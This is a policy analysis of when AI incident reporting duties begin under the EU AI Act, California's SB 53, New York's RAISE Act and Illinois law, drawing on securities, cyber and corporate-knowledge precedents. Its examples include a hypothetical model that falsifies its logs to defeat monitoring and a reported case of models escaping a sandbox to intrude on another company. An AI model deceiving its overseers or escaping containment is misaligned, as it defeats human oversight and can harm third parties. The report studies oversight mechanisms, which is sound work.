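# What a company must know before an AI incident becomes reportable

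## What makes an incident reportable, and what a company can be said to know

AI incident reporting laws require companies to tell a public authority about serious harm involving their AI systems and, in some cases, about dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. The European Union, California and New York have each passed one. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and dispatching ambulances. California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and according to the policy group Center Forward (2026), it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, whose reporting section takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two state laws apply to "frontier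 developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computational operations.

Under each of these laws, the duty to report depends on what the company knows or suspects as well as on what happened. It may begin when the company discovers the event, becomes aware of it, determines that it was an incident, reasonably believes that it was one, or suspects a link between the event and its system. These standards require different amounts of knowledge, and people disagree about which to use. With a low standard, authorities receive many false alarms, but a high one may delay reports until it is too late to act on them.

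### Definition, trigger and deadline

A reporting duty has three parts. The definition determines which events count. The trigger is the fact or state of knowledge that creates the duty. The deadline is how long the company has to report after the trigger.

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* found that the two laws define a "critical safety incident" identically but set different reporting deadlines. The term covers loss of control over a model, and tampering with or unauthorised access to its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), when these result in death or injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring also qualifies if it does so in a way that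 shows materially increased risk, even if nobody has come to harm. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred or have grounds for a reasonable belief that one has.

A reporting deadline depends on what starts the clock as well as on how many days are allowed. Suppose a company first notices something on day 0 and determines on day 21 that it was an incident. A 72-hour limit that runs from that determination expires on day 24, nine days after a 15-day limit that runs from first notice. In 2023 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial regulators, advised authorities writing rules on cyber incidents to choose the trigger and the time limit together. It recommended longer limits where the clock starts at detection, since the firm still has to work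 out what it has found, and shorter ones where the clock starts only after the firm has judged the incident serious. Actual rules do not always follow this pattern. Among the FSB's own examples, the Reserve Bank of India allows 2 to 6 hours from detection, while the US banking agencies allow 36 hours from the bank's own determination.

Cyber regulators have dealt with competing triggers for much longer than AI regulators have. *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023) summarises a US Department of Homeland Security review that counted 45 federal reporting requirements under 22 agencies. Some requirements start the reporting period when a company discovers an incident, some use a standard of reasonableness, and others start the period only once the company "makes the determination that" the incident is reportable.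 The AI laws use all three approaches.

### From a signal to proof

An invented case shows how knowledge builds up. A company sells an AI system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, and a city ambulance service uses it. The AI Act's definitions, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, make the company the provider because it developed the system and markets it under its own name. The ambulance service is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority.

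On Monday the provider's monitoring software logs an unusual number of low-urgency rankings. This is a raw signal, which could have many harmless explanations and which perhaps nobody reads. On Tuesday the ambulance service writes to the provider's support desk that a caller with chest pain waited fifty minutes and is now in intensive care. The support agent wonders whether the ranking played a part, which is suspicion. On Thursday an engineer finds that the system ranked the call as minor, and that an update the week before had changed how it handles callers who speak slowly. The company now has grounds for reasonable belief, because these facts would lead a reasonable person to think that an incident has occurred, whether or not anyone at the company has drawn that conclusion. The following week its lawyers make a determination that the event meets the legal definition. The company has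 proof of cause only six weeks later, when its engineers have replayed the call through the old and new versions, shown that the old one would have ranked it as urgent, and ruled out other reasons for the delay.

Reasonable belief is easy to confuse with a determination. A company makes a determination, usually at a meeting, which it can postpone. Reasonable belief depends on the facts its staff have learned, and an outsider can judge afterwards on which day those facts became sufficient.

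On Tuesday, then, the provider knew that an ambulance had been late and that a patient was in intensive care. It did not know whether this event met the legal definition, because that depended on how severe the injury was and on a lawyer's reading of "serious harm". It also did not know whether its system was the cause, since a dispatcher might have overridden the ranking or the crew might have been stuck in traffic. The provider learns these things from different people and different evidence, and it can learn them in any order. If the engineer had caught the fault in a routine test on Monday, the provider would have understood the defect before it knew of any patient.

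The separation is less clear in the statutes than in the example. EU law defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to the harm, so a company cannot be sure that an event meets the definition without some view of its cause. The Commission's draft guidance treats an indirect link as sufficient, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The European Commission's *Article 73* text sets an outer limit of 15 days from the day the company "becomes aware of the serious incident", which could mean awareness of the harm alone or of both the harm and its cause.

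The cause of an incident usually takes the longest to establish. The FSB observed that the root cause of a cyber incident at a financial firm may stay unknown for some time, that the firm can detect the incident well after it first occurs, and that in the early days the staff who could investigate are busy containing the damage. The cause of an AI incident may well be harder to establish, because a human decision often comes between the harmful output and the harm itself.

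### What a company knows

So far, this report has described a company as knowing things the way a person does. In law, "know" covers several situations, and it matters which of them a reporting trigger includes.

Actual knowledge is what people in the company in fact know, though the legal standard for it is looser than the everyday idea of knowledge. Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, points out that philosophers generally require knowledge to be true and justified belief, while criminal law does not require justification and accepts awareness of a high probability.

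Imputed knowledge, which lawyers also call constructive knowledge, is what the law treats a company as knowing. It can come from an employee. Under a doctrine called *respondeat superior*, US courts hold a company responsible for what its employees do and know within the scope of their jobs, so the support agent's Tuesday email could count as the provider's knowledge even if no manager saw it. Knowledge can also be imputed even if nobody knew, because the company should have known, for instance if any competent firm would have read its own monitoring log.

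Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied a rival's deep fryer from a foreign model that carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to search for patents without mentioning the copying. The Court held that a jury could treat this as knowledge of the patent. It refused to treat indifference to a known risk as knowledge, and it distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness (knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk) and negligence (failing to know what one should have known). In the ambulance case, a manager who thinks the update probably delayed the call and tells the engineer not to open the log is wilfully blind, while a manager who never arranged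 for anyone to read the logs is probably just negligent.

Diamantis counts wilful blindness as a form of constructive knowledge, whereas many lawyers use "constructive knowledge" mainly for what a company should have known. The difference is large in practice, because a company can be negligent without suspecting anything.

This is harder to apply to an organisation of thousands. In Diamantis's example, someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information needed to tell whether the total reaches five dollars, but does not know until they add it up. In a large company, the information may be split between people. The support agent may know about the patient, the engineer about the faulty update, and a lawyer in another country what the statute covers. If they never speak, nobody in the company knows that a reportable incident has occurred, even though together they have all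 the facts needed to tell.

US courts have two answers. Under the ordinary rule, a prosecutor must find one employee who had all the required knowledge, and here there is none. Under the "collective knowledge" doctrine, the company knows the sum of what its employees know. In the leading case, *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a jury had convicted the bank of wilfully failing to file reports on currency transactions. The trial judge had told the jurors that if employee A knew one facet of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into compartments. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* quotes the court: "The aggregate of those components constitutes the corporation's knowledge of a particular operation."

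The case is doubtful support for the collective knowledge doctrine. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, note that in assessing the bank's intent, the appeals court relied on a single head teller who knew the rule and chose not to file because the customer was a good one. Commentators also disagree about how widely courts have accepted the doctrine. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* describes it as widely adopted, while Diamantis finds only one court that has unambiguously endorsed it in criminal law since. Some of the disagreement comes from what a court is asked to combine. Nyquist and colleagues show that several judges would combine what employees know but would not combine innocent fragments into a guilty intention. A federal appeals court went further in a 2010 case under the False Claims Act, the statute against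 defrauding the US government, and rejected collective knowledge even as proof that a company acted knowingly. Justice Department officials said in 2025 that they did not want to hold companies liable for diffuse knowledge either.

The doubts about intent matter less for a reporting trigger, because whether a duty to report has begun depends on what the company knew. Intent matters mainly when a court decides how to punish a breach. The practical objection to attributing every employee's knowledge to the company is more serious. Diamantis quotes a federal court's warning that this "would likely paralyze a corporation". He proposes a sliding test, under which a court would be more willing to treat scattered information as knowledge when the company could have assembled it easily and when similar companies do assemble it.

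These are mostly American criminal cases, and they apply to the AI laws only by analogy. The three AI reporting provisions contain no rule on whose knowledge counts as the company's.

### Trigger words and deadlines in three laws

The table uses the official texts from the European Commission and the New York State Senate (*Section 1422*), and Counsel Stack's copy of California's section 22757.13. It uses The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73* for the infrastructure case, which Article 73 identifies only by a cross-reference.

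| Law | Event | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | Causal link established or reasonably likely | Immediately; at most 15 days after awareness |
| | Death of a person | Causal link established or suspected | Immediately; at most 10 days after awareness |
| | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness | Immediately; at most 2 days after awareness |
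| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days |
| | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovery of the risk | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Determination, or learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovery of the risk | 24 hours |

### Four positions on when the duty should begin

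Lawmakers can reasonably start the reporting clock at any of four points. The first is discovery, which California uses. A stricter version waits for the company to determine that an incident has occurred, so that authorities hear about events somebody has checked. The second is reasonable belief, which New York adds as an alternative to determination. The clock starts once the company has enough facts to support that belief, even if it has not made up its mind. The third is the EU's distinctive test, a likely causal link. A provider that sees a reasonable likelihood that its system contributed to the harm must report without waiting for proof. The fourth and most demanding is imputed knowledge, combined with a separate legal duty to monitor for incidents so that a company cannot escape the duty to report by failing to notice them.

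The four differ on when warning signs amount to awareness, how long a company may investigate before it reports, and whether a reporting duty that depends on knowledge discourages companies from looking for problems.

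## The case for reporting once an incident is discovered or determined

California's reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident. The US securities rule on cyberattacks starts the period later, when the company has determined that an attack matters to investors. New York has two triggers, one of which is when the company determines that an incident has occurred. People who favour these triggers want authorities to receive reports of what a company has established. Critics worry that a company could delay its report by investigating slowly.

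### What "discovering" means in California

SB 53's reporting rule, section 22757.13(c) of California's Business and Professions Code, requires a frontier developer to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident", according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. That authority need not be OES, although Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe the urgent notice as going there.

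The 24-hour rule is narrower than it seems because it applies only to critical safety incidents, nearly all of which involve harm that has already happened. If thieves copy a model's weights and seem about to use them in an attack, but nobody has yet been injured or killed, then on a literal reading the theft is not a critical safety incident and the developer has nothing to report.

The law does not define "discovering", and the word could mean at least three things. Suppose that on 1 March a model doing ordinary work inside a company falsifies its activity logs in a way that defeats the company's monitoring. On 3 March a separate program flags the mismatch in a queue, but nobody reads it until 10 March, when an engineer opens the queue and sees what the model did. On 31 March an internal review concludes that the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the definition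 requires when deception has hurt nobody.

| What starts the 15 days | Date in the example | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 1 March | 16 March |
| Being in a position to discover it | 3 March | 18 March |
| Discovering the event | 10 March | 25 March |
| Discovering that the event meets the definition | 31 March | 15 April |

The statute's wording rules out the reading in the top row, in which the deadline runs from the incident itself, but that reading has appeared in print. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for a September hearing, gives the deadline as 15 days "of the incident" in its opening summary and as 15 days from discovering it in its later pages. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* abbreviates the rule as that summary does. A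 deadline that ran from the incident could expire before the developer knew that anything had happened.

The section's wording favours the event reading. The 15-day paragraph refers to discovering an incident, while the 24-hour paragraph refers to discovering *that* an incident poses a risk. The drafters evidently knew how to describe reaching a conclusion, but didn't do so in the 15-day paragraph. They also let a developer amend its report if it discovers more information after filing, so they seem to have expected some first reports to be incomplete.

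A company's lawyer could answer that what the developer must discover is a "critical safety incident", which is a legal category, and that the reporting form must include the reasons the incident qualifies as one. The engineer could not have given those reasons on 10 March. This argument is strongest for deceptive behaviour, because there is arguably no incident to discover until somebody has assessed the risk. Still, a developer can work out its reasons during the 15 days, and it is hard to see why else it would need that long, since the form asks for only three other things: the date, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

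If it were enough that the developer could have discovered the incident, the law would treat it as having known on 3 March, because a competent company would have read the queue that day. A company could then gain nothing by neglecting its alerts. The text gives this reading little support, because to discover something ordinarily means to find it, and the section contains no phrase such as "should have discovered". The legislature dealt with detection elsewhere in the law. According to the Assembly committee, large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents. A developer that ignores its alerts may therefore breach its framework even though the 15 days have not begun.

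The event reading is the most convincing, mainly because the section sets no time limit for classifying an event. If the reporting period started only at classification, a developer that had all the facts on 10 March could keep its review open until the summer without missing a deadline. But the text does not settle the point, and a company could adopt the more lenient reading in good faith.

OES has not resolved the question either. Its public page on the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, directs developers and the public to a confidential reporting portal but does not explain what "discovering" means. Section 22757.13 lets the office make regulations only on which federal reporting rules can substitute for California's. OES officials' comments on the law have been about which events count. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that one official told an August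 2026 legislative hearing that a break-in by OpenAI's models at another AI company, Hugging Face, "did not meet the threshold".

### The securities rule

A public company in the United States uses Form 8-K to tell investors about important events between its regular financial reports. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) added Item 1.05, which requires a company to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material. An incident is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder's investment decision.

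The SEC (2023) explained in its release on the rule that it had seen from the start how a company could postpone the deadline under this trigger by delaying its determination. Its first draft, in March 2022, therefore told companies to decide "as soon as reasonably practicable after discovery of the incident". Several commenters replied that this would push companies to decide before they had enough information. The SEC partly agreed, and the final rule requires a determination "without unreasonable delay", which still forbids stalling but gives companies more time to investigate than the draft did.

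The SEC also gave examples of what it would treat as unreasonable delay. If a board committee makes the decision, the company may not deliberately postpone the committee's meeting past the time it normally takes to convene. It may not rewrite its procedures during an incident to extend the deadline for assessing severity, or change the criteria for telling senior managers. It also may not wait until it understands everything. If intruders have reached a company's most important systems, the company may know enough to call the incident material while it is still working out how much they took.

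Some commenters wanted the reporting period to start only after the company had contained the attack or repaired the damage. Others wanted a numerical trigger, such as a loss above a set share of revenue. The SEC rejected both proposals. It cited evidence that late disclosure leaves shares mispriced and that insiders and attackers can trade on what they know, and it noted that some serious harms, such as damage to a company's reputation, are hard to quantify. The rule allows a delay of up to 60 days, or 120 in extraordinary national security cases, if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to public safety or national security. The SEC may grant more time.

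### Why a company might reasonably wait

Supporters of a later trigger mostly argue that it makes reports more accurate. Commenters on the SEC's draft feared "false positives", incidents that look material at first and turn out not to be. The SEC accepted that judging materiality "necessitates an informed and deliberative process" and that most companies could not do it on the day they discovered an attack. An AI developer has a similar problem. On 10 March the engineer in the example could have told the state that a model had falsified its logs, but could not have said whether this was a bug or evidence of a catastrophic risk.

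This argument is weaker in California than in securities law. Investors trade on a Form 8-K within minutes, so a mistaken one can cost people money before the company corrects it. A report to OES is exempt from the state's public records law, and the developer can amend it. A false alarm mostly wastes officials' time, although enough of them could lead officials to overlook important reports.

The argument from expertise is more specific to AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as trusting frontier companies because they hold much of the relevant technical knowledge. The people who trained a model are usually best placed to judge whether its behaviour was dangerous, and authorities who receive raw logs without that judgement may have to ask the company what the logs mean. According to the guide, however, government bodies must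 also be able to verify what companies tell them, and they cannot do this for an incident they have not heard about.

Supporters also say that a determination makes the law certain. A company knows when it made the decision and can prove it from the minutes of a meeting, whereas people can argue for years about the day on which scattered warnings added up to knowledge. One commenter told the SEC that even the stricter draft wording gave companies "the appropriate degree of flexibility to conduct a thorough assessment". Others found the same wording too vague for a company to tell whether it had complied. Any clause against delaying the decision makes the law less certain, because the company and the regulator can disagree about whether the decision came soon enough.

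Item 1.05 has not produced the hoped-for certainty. In SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), five financial trade groups reported "significant confusion" about whether to file under Item 1.05, under the form's item for voluntary disclosures, or not at all. They added that SEC staff had sent comment letters to most of the companies that filed under Item 1.05 in its first seven months. Hunton's *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting* describes one dispute, over whether an incident could be material even if it had no material effect on a company's operations or finances. SEC staff challenged the first company to argue that it could, then let several others make much the same argument. The trade groups want the SEC to repeal Item 1.05, so they have reason to stress its failures, but the comment letters are on record. The disagreements were largely about what "material" means, and an AI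 developer would face the same difficulty with "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The last argument is that during an emergency, as the FSB observed, the staff who could investigate are busy containing the damage. The trade groups complained that companies had to disclose an incident "even if it is ongoing", and Infosecurity Magazine's *US Banks Urge SEC to Repeal Cyber Disclosure Rule* reports that they also said the rule strained their resources. California's law partly meets this concern by separating the urgent warning from the full report. The Assembly committee explained that police can respond to a danger faster than OES can, and that a developer that has alerted the police would still have 15 days to file with OES.

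A report also distracts engineers less when it has to contain less. The SEC made its four-day limit easier to meet by dropping several disclosures that its draft rule would have required, including whether the incident was continuing and whether the company had fixed it. During a crisis, a company can write a few sentences more easily than a technical account, so the concern about emergencies is at least as good a reason for short first reports as for late ones.

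A company can disclose an attack before it determines whether the attack was material. The SEC confirmed that a company may warn government bodies and similar businesses as soon as it discovers an attack, and that doing so does not by itself mean the company has found the attack material. The company may also tell investors early, but Gerding (2024), in *SEC Corporation Finance Chief Addresses Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents*, added that it must still decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident was material.

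### Who controls the start of the clock

The main objection is that the company decides when its own deadline begins. This need not involve dishonesty, since someone has to decide which alerts reach an engineer, which of those reach a lawyer, and how often the review committee meets. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's description of its plans for AI safety incidents, which include the company's own "escalation thresholds". Every large company needs such thresholds, but where the law requires a report only after a determination, a high threshold delays the report and may prevent it altogether.

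Outsiders cannot easily tell when this has happened. In August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that examined SB 53, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law, according to Mission Local. A developer that has sent OES no report may have had no incident, may have failed to notice one, or may still be reviewing one.

Defenders of a determination trigger point first to delay clauses like the SEC's, which let a regulator review how long a company took and ask why. The SEC's examples would catch a company that slowed down once it saw trouble coming, but they are less useful against one that was always slow. The SEC said that following "normal internal practices" would be enough to show good faith, so a company that had adopted a slow review process years earlier would have a good defence. SB 53's reporting section has no delay clause.

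Reports from the public offer another check, because a company cannot control when other people notice an incident. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 lets anyone report a critical safety incident to OES. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's, and the section does not require it to pass a public report on to the developer. Outsiders also see only what happens outside the company, so they would not have known about the falsified logs. The securities rule has even drawn a complaint from an attacker. The trade groups' petition cites a 2023 case in which the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that MeridianLink had failed to disclose a breach. The groups rightly count this as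 extortion, but it also shows how outside pressure can make it harder for a company to keep quiet about an incident.

For incidents that stay inside a company, the remaining check is its staff. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents if they go to the state Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's disclosure rules. How much this protection helps depends on what "discovering" means. On the event reading, the engineer who read the logs on 10 March could report a missed deadline on 26 March. If the clock starts only when the company classifies the event, no deadline has passed. The engineer would then have to rely on the law's other ground for protection, which is reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public.

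## The case for reporting on reasonable belief

New York uses two triggers, so a developer gains little by delaying its decision on whether an incident has occurred. From 1 January 2027, section 1422 of the state's General Business Law will require a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of either determining that one has occurred or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's financial regulator.

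An engineer saw on 10 March that the model had falsified its activity logs, and the company concluded in its review on 31 March that the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Suppose that on 13 March a second engineer ruled out a software bug and found the same falsification in four other jobs. Under a determination trigger alone, the report would be due on 3 April, and the company could delay that deadline by postponing the review. Under the belief trigger, the report would be due on 16 March regardless of the review date, provided that the facts known on 13 March were sufficient for a reasonable belief.

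Nobody at the company has to hold the belief, so a manager who remains unconvinced cannot stop the reporting period from running. By the time a company decides that an incident has occurred, it will usually have had enough facts to support a reasonable belief, so the determination trigger adds little. It matters mainly when a cautious company decides early, on weak evidence.

Because the section uses the word "or", a developer that had sufficient facts on 13 March, made its determination on 31 March and reported on 2 April could claim that it complied by reporting within 72 hours of its determination. On that reading, a late determination would excuse a missed deadline, and the belief trigger would apply only to companies that never made a determination. A court would probably hold that the earlier deadline governs, but the section does not specify this.

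The belief trigger also does not cover the most urgent cases. The 24-hour duty to warn of an imminent risk begins, as in California, when the developer "discovers" the risk. If a developer has good grounds to fear such a risk but has not confirmed it, only the 72-hour limit applies on a literal reading.

### How the wording reached New York

The belief trigger appeared earlier in SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024. It gave developers 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" after learning of it, or after learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one had occurred (archived in AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. SB 53, which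 he signed a year later, has neither the belief trigger nor the 72-hour limit for ordinary reports.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, also had a 72-hour limit, but accounts differ on what triggered it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes the period as starting when a developer determined that a "safety incident" had occurred. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) states that companies would also have had to report threats they believed to be imminent.

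Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing nearly all of the bill with California's text. According to City & State New York, her version would have given companies 15 days and required reports only of incidents that had definitely taken place. ("Definitely" is the outlet's interpretation, since California's law refers to discovery.) The talks seemed deadlocked, but legislators eventually won back the 72-hour limit and the duty to report on reasonable belief. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, add that technology companies pressed their views aggressively and that "strong efforts" to extend the limit to as many as 15 days failed.

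Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. Her memo mentioned the determination trigger but not reasonable belief. She wrote that developers would report within 72 hours of "having made or reached the determination that a critical safety incident has occurred". However, City & State had already included reasonable belief in its account of the deal that month, so she more likely shortened the terms in her memo than described different ones.

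The memo also said that a developer would be able to describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting on a model that an unaffiliated third party had modified. Section 1422 does not say this, but a developer could presumably explain those limits in the short statement that the reporting form requires.

A bill introduced in January 2026 repealed the 2025 text and replaced it with the current one, which contains both triggers. Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

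There is little public explanation of why both triggers survived. In its findings, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the legislature argues for timely reporting on the grounds that authorities need to hear promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". That supports an early trigger, but the finding does not mention reasonable belief. The legislators' comments to reporters show their motive more clearly. Assembly Member Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, said they had "moved it beyond SB 53". The belief trigger also matches SB 1047's almost word for word, which suggests that the drafters took it from there, directly or through the 2025 bill.

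New York's legislators kept the early trigger but narrowed the definition of an incident. SB 1047 counted any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm through, for example, the theft of a model's weights or a critical failure of the developer's controls. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the 2025 New York bill also covered events that demonstrably increased this risk, but the amended law uses California's narrower definition. Under SB 1047, a developer with good reason to think that thieves had copied its weights would have had three days to report. Under New York's amended law, it may not have to report until somebody is hurt, even if it strongly believes the theft occurred.

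### Illinois uses reasonable belief alone

Illinois became the third state to regulate frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, MeriTalk reports, and it takes effect the same day as New York's law.

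Illinois requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that there has been one. The wording is from the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the same test from the law as enacted. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the 72-hour window matches New York's. Unlike New York, though, Illinois has no trigger based on the developer's own determination that an incident occurred, so a developer there cannot argue that a late decision gave it a fresh 72 hours. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and to its Attorney General, who could sue over a late report.

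### The federal cyber law

The US Congress chose a similar standard for cyberattacks in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, known as CIRCIA. The law requires a company in a sector such as energy, health care or communications to report a serious incident within 72 hours after it "reasonably believes" that the incident has occurred.

Read literally, this differs from the New York wording. A company reasonably believes something only if it believes it and has good grounds to. If a company had ample evidence of an incident but its managers honestly failed to draw the conclusion, it could argue that it did not yet believe one had occurred. The New York and Illinois tests rule out this argument because they depend only on whether the facts were sufficient. The difference may be small in practice. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which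 will administer the law, referred in its April 2024 proposed rule to when a company "should have" reasonably believed that an incident occurred, which is close to New York's test.

CISA gave guidance on reasonable belief but declined to define the phrase or fix a point at which the belief always arises. Sometimes the belief is immediate, as when a company is locked out of its systems and receives a ransom demand at the same moment. More often, a company needs a preliminary analysis to rule out harmless causes or see how far the damage extends. CISA expects this analysis to usually take "hours, not days" and to be done by technical experts, not executives. Its draft would also require a company to begin the analysis as soon as reasonably practicable after becoming aware of an incident.

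Several companies and trade groups told CISA that a reasonable belief exists only once a company has confirmed the incident. CISA disagreed and called reasonable belief "a much lower threshold". The agency argued that Congress would have said so if it had wanted the reporting period to start at confirmation. CISA also thought that few companies, if any, would need to finish an extended investigation before forming that belief.

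None of this is binding yet. CISA held public meetings on the draft in June 2026 and sent a final rule to the White House on 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). The rule was still awaiting review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Fein, Skeath and Leslie's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) gives 90 days as the usual maximum for such a review, so this one could last until the end of December. Congress wrote the 72-hour limit and the words "reasonably believes" into the statute, so CISA cannot change them, but it could still change its guidance on preliminary analysis.

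### Why report before the company is sure

The best argument for the belief trigger is that the company does not control the deadline but also does not have to report every alert. Under the securities rule, a company that decides slowly can argue that it followed its normal procedures, but under the belief trigger that defence fails once the company has the facts. An investigator can compare the engineers' messages with the date of the report, and does not have to show that anyone delayed on purpose.

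Early reports are also more useful. CISA wants them quickly so it can spot attackers' methods and warn other companies before they become victims. A similar argument applies to AI. If one developer's model finds a way to defeat a common monitoring technique, other developers using that technique would want to know within days, and they could start checking their own systems before anyone had explained the cause. New York lets DFS pass reports to other government bodies, but the section does not require it to warn other developers, so this benefit depends on what officials do with the reports.

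A reasonable-belief trigger still excludes many suspicions. A rule that covered any suspicion could have required a report on 3 March, when the monitoring program flagged the mismatch, and another on 10 March, before anybody had ruled out a bug. The belief trigger gives an expert time to rule out the ordinary explanations, which is the work supporters of a determination trigger most want to protect.

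For a developer that operates across the country, reasonable belief will probably become the standard that matters. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. A developer that has reported an incident to New York and Illinois could hardly tell California that it had not yet discovered the incident. California's longer deadline would still give it more time to file there, but the uncertainty over what "discovering" means would matter less.

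### Hindsight

CISA concedes that the point at which a company should have formed a reasonable belief "is subjective" and depends on the facts of each case. A court would review a decision the company made while events were still unclear, and would do so knowing how they turned out. An odd log entry looks far more ominous to someone who knows that people later died. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one, so a company has reason to worry that a judge will second-guess it.

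Legally, a court should consider only the facts the company had at the time. If the engineer had written down on 10 March why a bug was still the most likely explanation, that note would be good evidence that the facts were not yet sufficient. But people find it hard to ignore an outcome they know, and a written standard does not fix that. A determination trigger does not entirely avoid the problem either, because a regulator enforcing a clause against unreasonable delay also judges in hindsight.

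A company can also protect itself by reporting early. The developer can amend its report, and the public cannot obtain the report under New York's freedom of information law. The state prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that reports an apparent deception and later traces it to a bug should therefore be safe from that prohibition.

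If every company does this, officials will receive many reports that turn out to be false alarms. Fein and colleagues describe participants at the CISA meetings who feared that the draft rule would inundate the agency with low-value information. Their main complaint was the rule's broad definition of an incident. The same outcome is less likely in New York's case because its definition is narrow and few companies train frontier models. The early trigger would have produced many more reports under SB 1047, where a serious failure of controls could be an incident even if nobody had been hurt.

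### Seventy-two hours

Companies also object that three days is too short to diagnose a technical failure. At the CISA meetings, they complained about both the 72-hour limit and the amount of information the agency wanted within it. CISA replied that a company could send a report with limited details and supplement it later. Its draft allows answers such as "unknown at this time".

New York's form has the same four items as California's, and only one of them, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, requires analysis. A developer with enough facts for a reasonable belief can give those facts as its reasons, and it does not have to explain why the model behaved as it did. The 72 hours also begin only after the preliminary analysis has produced enough facts, so the company in the example had three days to rule out a bug and another three to write the report.

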